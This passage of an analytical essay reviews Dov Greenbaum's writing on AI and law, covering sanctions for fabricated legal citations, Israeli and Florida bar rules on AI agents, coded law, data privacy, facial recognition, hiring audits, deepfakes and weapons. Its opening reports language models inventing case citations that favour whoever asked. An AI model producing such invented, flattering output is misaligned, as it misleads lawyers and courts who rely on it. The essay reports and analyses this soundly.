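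Nick Hafen, who heads legal technology education at Brigham Young University's law school, told the ABA Journal that language models are "prediction engines, not search engines". He said errors fall significantly, but don't disappear, if the software first retrieves real documents for the model to work from. A model can still misstate what a real case decided. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* adds that what models invent often favors the person who asked, which makes it especially tempting to a lawyer looking for support.

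Israeli lawyers have a further reason for caution. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande writes in *Israeli Supreme Court Steps Up Sanctions for Unchecked Use of AI Products* that general-purpose chatbots have no direct access to Israeli case law because it is mostly held in paid databases. Ravia and Hammer (2025) reported in *Landmark Israeli Supreme Court Ruling on AI in Legal Proceedings* that in early 2025 the Supreme Court criticized a lawyer who had relied on fabricated AI output when citing 36 cases in a divorce dispute.

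In late December 2025, the president of the Supreme Court ordered a litigant without a lawyer to pay the state 5,000 shekels (roughly $1,500) for citing nonexistent legal provisions. Lower courts had already ordered lawyers to pay between 1,000 and 8,000 shekels.

American penalties can be much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that a federal judge in Oregon had ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in sanctions over 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations. In Alabama, a family lost its appeal in a trust dispute because of its lawyer's false citations.

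These cases don't refute Greenbaum's prediction, because a lawyer could have a duty both to use AI and to check its work. But they do show that failing to check AI's work is easier to punish than failing to use AI. The opposing lawyer can easily check whether a cited case exists and has every reason to do so, while a precedent that a lawyer never found usually goes unnoticed. The sanctions may even give risk-averse firms a reason to put off using AI, the opposite of the effect Greenbaum expected from malpractice law.

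Greenbaum doesn't appear to have written about fabricated citations. CTech's list of his columns ends in January 2023, five months before a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case. He came closest in his December 2022 column on ChatGPT, where he quoted the chatbot's statement that it selects the most probable response. This is roughly why false citations occur, but he used the quotation to argue about copyright.

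### The Israel Bar's rules on AI agents

On September 17, 2026, the Israel Bar Association's national ethics committee published an updated opinion for the country's roughly 100,000 lawyers. The opinion deals particularly with AI agents, which can plan a series of steps, choose tools and act on other computer systems without human intervention. Dobrovitsky's report on the opinion (2026), also in Hebrew, quotes its main rules.

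Lawyers may not let an AI agent make important decisions about a case or give independent legal advice. An agent may not file pleadings, serve binding documents or take other legal steps without adequate human supervision and approval. It may carry out technical tasks if a person has already made the underlying decision and the tasks are limited, documented and reversible. An agent could sort a client's documents into folders, for example, but it couldn't send the other side a settlement offer on its own. The lawyer remains responsible and may not "hide behind" the AI's output.

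The opinion and the 2018 column agree that AI can be useful to lawyers and that confidential information needs protection. Greenbaum expected legal pressure to make reluctant firms adopt AI, but the rules Dobrovitsky reported restrict how lawyers use it without requiring anyone to do so. The 2017 article forecast that software would replace most lawyers. The rules make that harder because an Israeli lawyer must still supervise an AI agent, however capable it becomes, and the firm can bill for the time this takes.

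American bar associations are working on the same problem. The Florida Bar's proposed opinion is stricter about certain tasks and would prohibit agents from ever taking depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) or negotiating claims, according to Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Israel's approach depends more on how closely a lawyer supervises the agent. This is more flexible, but a busy lawyer can approve an agent's work without reading it carefully. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover competence with AI tools, fees, and checking the tools' work.

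### Law written as code

In *The rule of law?*, Greenbaum (October 2021) imagined how rules as code, which his students studied that academic year, might work in daily life and reduce the need for lawyers in a different way. A person would enter the facts of a situation into a phone app and learn which law applied. A self-driving car could load the local traffic rules as it entered New York City, where drivers generally may not turn right on a red light. A startup could check whether its product was legal before launching it.

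Greenbaum distinguished between putting existing laws into a digital format that machines can read and rewriting them so that machines can carry them out. The second is far more ambitious. Governments would have to choose a programming language, define legal concepts consistently and decide who is liable when an error in the code misstates the law.

Greenbaum also recognized that legislatures sometimes make laws vague on purpose, so that judges can adapt them to new circumstances. New businesses can benefit from this vagueness too. Uber persuaded regulators in many places to interpret existing laws in a way that let it operate, but failed to do so in others.

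His column doesn't discuss reasonableness, probably the clearest example of the problem. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is easy to code, but a duty to drive at a reasonable speed depends on the rain, the traffic, the children near the road and much else that nobody can list in advance. If the app asks the driver whether the speed was reasonable, the driver has to answer the question the app was supposed to answer.

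Suffolk LIT Lab's *Representing Law as Code* explains why this is hard even for experts. Lawyers normally apply a rule to one set of facts, but a programmer has to apply it to every possible set at once. An article in The Conversation on coded rules points out that the programmer must also choose an interpretation. A judge would otherwise often make that choice. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* predicts that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, just as attempts to replace every flexible standard with a fixed rule have failed.

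Fair use is another flexible standard. The Watson project took a more promising approach to it, trying to learn from past decisions instead of writing out a complete rule. A modern language model can go further and give an opinion on whether a driver's speed was reasonable. But its answer may change with the wording of the question, so it can't provide the certainty that attracted Greenbaum to coded law.

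## How AI should be regulated, and for what purposes

In October 2021, Greenbaum imagined translating laws into code, which leaves open who should write the laws. He took up that question for AI a week later. His other columns on regulation mostly deal with one technology each, and they differ on how soon governments should act.

### Who should write the rules

In *AI Ethics*, Greenbaum (2021) described guidelines that China's science ministry had just released. Under the six basic rules, AI should improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, stay under human control and be accountable. The sixth rule was that the government should teach people about AI ethics. Developers should give people ways to override a system, stop dealing with it or shut it down. Another 18 requirements included emergency measures against rogue AI and a ban on using AI to endanger public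 safety or national security.

Greenbaum wasn't sure anyone outside China would trust these rules, and mentioned the American government's long distrust of Chinese technology companies. The ban gives some reason for doubt, because a government that decides for itself what endangers national security can use such a ban against a dangerous weapon or a chatbot that criticizes officials.

Greenbaum also had doubts about companies. The World Economic Forum had recommended that they appoint a chief AI ethics officer and train their staff, including middle managers. But Google had recently fired two prominent ethics researchers, for reasons he called suspect, and Facebook was being criticized for misinformation on its site. If a company can fire its ethics officer, the officer has little power when ethics conflicts with revenue.

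The subheading also mentions American priorities, but Greenbaum wrote almost nothing about them. He didn't name anyone he would trust to set the rules. His practical suggestion was education, and he announced a short course his institute had developed with Microsoft. A course may help an engineer notice that a system is biased, but it doesn't give them the power to stop its release.

### Intimate facts from ordinary data

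Greenbaum's most specific proposal is the 2019 scheme for classifying personal data. It addresses the problem that sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary data, which Greenbaum had already raised in September 2018 as a reason to stop dividing data into those two classes. For example, a supermarket that never asks about health might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, a fact the law would protect strictly in her medical file.

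Greenbaum (2019), in *Current Privacy Legislation Fails in Defining Sensitive Data*, added evidence that removing names gives little protection. Researchers at the University of Texas had extracted personal information from film ratings that Netflix released without names. He also reported that a British group had re-identified 99.98% of an anonymous data set, but the group had actually estimated that 15 facts, such as age, sex and marital status, would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. If a nameless record describes a 58-year-old widower with four children in a small town, probably only one man fits, and anyone who knows him can read the rest of the record.

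Greenbaum proposed replacing the two classes with three levels of protection:

- **Strictest:** data that describes a person, including health, political opinions, religion, criminal history and biometric data
- **Middle:** identity data that someone has cleaned and organized, so that it is easy to match with other data sets
- **Lightest:** raw identity data in bulk, such as names, locations and identity numbers

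He used an example from genetics to explain the difference between describing a person and identifying one. The FBI's DNA database uses stretches of DNA that distinguish one person from another but reveal nothing about health or character. He compared them to a government identity number.

The scheme works fairly well for a pharmacy's record of one customer's purchases over five years. Once the pharmacy has organized the record, it would belong at the middle level and get more protection than ordinary data usually does. But it would still rank below a single blood-pressure reading, which is health data, even if the purchases included insulin and antidepressants and revealed far more. So the levels mostly sort data by type, although CTech's summary suggests they rank it by descriptive accuracy.

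A location record is a harder test. Suppose a company stores the position of a customer's phone every ten minutes for a year. This is raw data, so it gets the lightest protection. Yet anyone can sort it by time of day to find where the customer sleeps and works, and which clinic or mosque the customer visits. Greenbaum's answer was that most thieves aren't skilled enough to make much use of messy data. This was a weak answer in 2019, and it is weaker now that AI can easily clean up a messy file. He seems to have seen the danger himself. According to CTech, he argued a week later that regulators of shared e-scooters should worry about what companies do with riders' data.

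Greenbaum also thought that being identified is clearly less frightening than being described, but this depends on who is looking. If a woman is hiding from a violent former husband, her address is the most dangerous information in her file.

Legislators have mostly kept the categories Greenbaum wanted to abandon. TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, reports that new laws overwhelmingly recognize sensitive data as a separate class, even in the United States. An amendment to Israel's privacy law that took effect in August 2025 introduced a new definition of personal data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key Definitions* (2025), but the law still gives extra protection to a list of especially sensitive kinds. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact is itself sensitive. This closes the gap Greenbaum found, but AI can infer so much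 that almost any data might now qualify as sensitive.

Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, proposed regulating according to harm and risk instead. This suits the location record better, because the record is fairly harmless when a taxi app uses it to send a car and dangerous when a stalker buys it. But it gives companies less certainty. A company can look up whether its data is on a list, but it has to judge risk itself and has an interest in judging it low.

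### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is designed to identify people, so it is hard to reconcile with Greenbaum's view that identification is the smaller danger. He had written about the technology with Sharon Nakar in a 2017 law review article, *Now You See Me. Now You Still Do*, whose subtitle refers to a "growing lack of privacy". Bigos (2021) cites the article when discussing the public's lack of knowledge.

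In *Where Everybody Knows Your Face*, Greenbaum (2019) described two tests of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. Researchers at MIT found that it mistook 19% of women, and 31% of darker-skinned women, for men. This is only indirect evidence about wrongful arrests, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a more relevant test, comparing all 535 members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software returned 28 false matches. People of color made up 39% of these but 20% of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a lower confidence setting than it recommended for police.

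Greenbaum thought the bias in facial recognition was probably unintentional and came from training data dominated by white men. In *Unmasking the potential and risks of facial recognition technologies*, Greenbaum (2020) added that police could misuse even an unbiased system by trusting it too much. For example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn and held him for more than a day, reportedly because software matched him to a blurry image from a jewelry theft. The department's procedure did not allow an arrest on a match alone.

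Such a rule is sensible because a match is a reason to investigate someone but is very poor evidence of guilt on its own. If the software wrongly matches only one face in 100,000, and police search a database of 10 million, they should expect about 100 false matches and at most one correct match.

Greenbaum conceded that the technology would help catch criminals and that many consumer uses were innocuous. He also warned that if society moved away from it too quickly, people might struggle to return to it once the science improved. He drew this lesson from the pandemic, when reversals in official advice on masks damaged trust. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a city can repeal a ban within weeks, which is much easier than undoing a leak of facial data, since people can't replace their faces, as Greenbaum himself pointed out.

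Neither column proposes a specific rule. In 2020 Greenbaum wanted the bias and overreliance solved before police adopted the technology as standard procedure, and he noted that there were no standards for when and how to use it. In 2019 he described the Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data. The state's supreme court had just ruled that the amusement park company Six Flags could be liable for breaking that law even if the teenagers whose data it collected had suffered no further harm. Greenbaum expected more companies to withhold "fun applications" from states with strict laws, as Google had done with an app that matched selfies to famous paintings. The right to refuse matters much more than access to that app. The lawsuits are a more serious drawback, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle one.

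Detroit has since adopted a narrower remedy. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a match, or on a photo lineup that followed directly from one. The lineup restriction matters because a witness who picks the software's suspect may only be repeating the software's mistake.

### Hiring and deepfakes

In *When AI goes too far*, Greenbaum (2021) discussed a New York City bill on software that assesses job applicants, where the harm was again bias. Amazon had built a hiring tool that allegedly preferred men because it had learned mostly from men's résumés. Custom systems could have the same problem, since they learn and repeat an employer's past preferences. Greenbaum conceded that the pandemic had made video analysis arguably necessary for employers who never met their applicants. HireVue, which sells such analysis, claimed to have interviewed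 nearly six million people in 2020.

Greenbaum did not support any particular rule. He reported praise for the bill's bias audits, criticism that they could give bad software legal protection, and others' suggestion that a human always take part in decisions about health, housing and careers. He also discussed rankings of the most cited law professors, which omit their work in other fields. This shows that a simple count can also be unfair, though Greenbaum, a geneticist as well as a lawyer, is the kind of scholar this omission disadvantages.

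The bill became law, and the city began enforcing it in 2023. An auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.6. The critics Greenbaum quoted were largely right. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit also ignores age bias, one of Greenbaum's concerns.

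Greenbaum found deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, a harder problem. In *Deepfakes Are Good for More Than Just Manipulating Voters*, Greenbaum (2019) suggested that the most harmful fakes might appear long before an election, when voters are less suspicious, and could create false memories for a later story to build on. He also described the "liar's dividend", which lets politicians and parties in court dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

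Greenbaum gave one benefit of deepfakes, advertising in which a celebrity seems to speak to each customer personally. This mostly benefits the advertiser, and a political campaign could use the same technique to manipulate voters. He also asked whether a rule should exempt satire, but he proposed no rule. He had good reason to hesitate, because an ordinary photograph with a false caption, which a ban on deepfakes would not cover, can mislead people just as well. A ban on deceiving voters would cover both, but a court would then have to decide in the middle of a campaign what is true.

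### Neurotechnology and early laws

Two weeks after his proposal on sensitive data, Greenbaum warned against legislating too soon. *Hype Over Neruotechnologies Can Drive Legislators to Jump the Gun* (Greenbaum, 2019) discusses headsets and implants that read or stimulate the brain. Marketers exaggerate what these devices can do, and lawmakers who believe them may regulate dangers that don't exist yet. Such a law can "choke off valuable directions of invention" that would never have caused the harm lawmakers feared.

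Greenbaum's example from genetics was a new California law against selling gene-editing kits without a notice that they are not for self-administration. He predicted that it would lead amateur experimenters to work in secret. That is hard to believe, because the law only requires a notice and, as he also said, has no real means of enforcement.

His general warning has held up better. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, had hoped to begin human trials in 2020 but did not implant its first device in a person until 2024. Kristen Mathews (2025), a partner at the law firm Cooley, made much the same argument as Greenbaum, telling *The Guardian* that "sci-fi hype" could lead to laws that hold back useful medical devices. An article highlighted by the University of Pennsylvania reports that several American states have nevertheless passed laws to protect brain data. Greenbaum was still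 working on the subject in March 2026, when he gave a talk on neurotechnology and its regulation at the University of Toronto.

Greenbaum called for immediate rules on truthful advertising of neurotechnology and on explaining how the devices work, because some were no better than chance at decoding brain signals. This suggests a principle that would fit most of his columns, that regulators should act on harms that are already happening and wait for evidence before restricting a technology because of what it might do later. Williams had already gone to jail and Amazon's tool had already favored men, but nobody was yet using headsets to control minds.

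The principle doesn't fit everything he wrote. In November 2022, according to CTech, he called for the legal problems of the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) to be dealt with "sooner rather than later" so that large companies would invest, though the metaverse was at least as overhyped as neurotechnology. In both columns, Greenbaum was concerned with innovation. He favored early law where uncertainty was deterring investors and opposed it where a restriction might deter them. This matches his institute's stated aim of promoting "judicious innovation".

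Concern for innovation is a poor guide to regulation when harm is hard to undo. If lawmakers wait for proof that a database of faces is dangerous, that proof may come only when the data leaks, which nobody can reverse. A better rule would also take into account whether people could recover from a mistake. Lawmakers could then wait to regulate a headset whose only fault is that it doesn't work, but act early to protect the brain data it collects.

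### Weapons and human control

Greenbaum was less sure about human control of weapons than about human control of arrests. Hayadan reported that in his 2016 lecture he said AI was already used in Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets. He argued that people still had to be in the loop, because otherwise nobody would be responsible, but that people also "add mistakes to the system".

In December 2019, Greenbaum (2019) gave more reasons for doubt in *AI, War, and Hanukkah*. He wrote that a chain of command can put too many people in the loop, that a weapon may need to respond after losing contact with headquarters, and that machines don't get tired. He also saw dangers in removing people. Machines might react so fast that they commit a country to a fight before anyone tries diplomacy, and they can fail badly on corrupted data.

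These points don't apply equally to every weapon. Iron Dome's operators have seconds to act, and a mistaken interception usually wastes only a missile. A mistaken drone strike can kill a family, and operators often have time to check, so it makes sense to demand much closer human control over drone strikes than over Iron Dome.

Greenbaum thought workable international rules might be decades away, because countries don't agree on what AI is. A treaty could avoid this problem by covering any weapon that chooses and attacks a target without human approval. His own example of the Phalanx gun on warships supports this, because the gun fires by itself without necessarily using AI.

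Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard as targets are generated faster, because officers may not have time to examine the intelligence behind each one. Liran Antebi, a Tel Aviv University researcher quoted by CTech, said that Israel's military generated 200 targets in 12 days in 2021, or about 17 a day. That work had once taken a year.

### Israel, Europe and the United States

Since his CTech columns ended, Greenbaum's public work on regulation has consisted largely of conferences. Reichman University's *AI Summit* (2024) reports that he opened an event on AI policy by comparing the fear that AI will make people less intelligent with Socrates's fear that writing would make them forgetful. He also mentioned the problem of reconciling AI's values with human values. He then moderated a panel on self-regulation with speakers from Google, the insurer Lemonade, the defense company Elbit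 and DiA, which makes medical imaging software. The report does not describe his views on which rules Israel should adopt.

The Zvi Meitar Institute held two more AI conferences in December 2024, one with the innovation ministry and one with the Tel Aviv district of the Israel Bar Association. According to *Shaping AI's Future*, the main conclusion of the first was that government, universities and industry need to work together. The institute's November 2025 conference was about whether people can govern intelligence they don't yet fully understand.

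In December 2023, Israel's government set out a soft-law approach, which relies on guidelines, standards and codes without binding force. It left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field, so the health ministry, for example, would handle medical AI and the banking supervisor would handle AI in lending. Danny Horin, a legal adviser to the innovation ministry, told the 2024 summit that the policy had to be flexible enough for developments such as ChatGPT. Aviv Gaon, who teaches law at Reichman, argued there that Israel needed a comprehensive framework. Dat and Rachum-Twaig explained in *Legal Implications of AI in Israel* (2024) that the country still had no such framework in July 2024. In April 2026, the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande was still discussing the reasons for the delay.

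The EU chose to regulate AI through binding law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which White & Case describes as the first comprehensive framework to cover AI across all sectors. It bans some practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places and the use of AI to infer workers' emotions. It requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter duties for satire. Uses such as hiring count as high-risk and carry detailed obligations. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for hiring.

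The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so much of its binding AI law comes from states and cities. In CTech's *Vered Zlaikha on challenges, risk management, and regulation*, Zlaikha, an Israeli lawyer, advised companies to prepare for these laws, particularly New York's rules on employment. Israel's use of soft law therefore does little to spare Israeli companies that sell abroad from binding rules there.

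It matters more to people in Israel. Suppose the same software rejects applicants in New York, Paris and Tel Aviv. The employer must notify the New York applicant that it uses the software, and the applicant can look up the audit. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Paris applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. Israeli law also forbids discrimination in hiring, but it imposes no specific duty to disclose the software, so the Tel Aviv applicant may never learn that there was anything to challenge.
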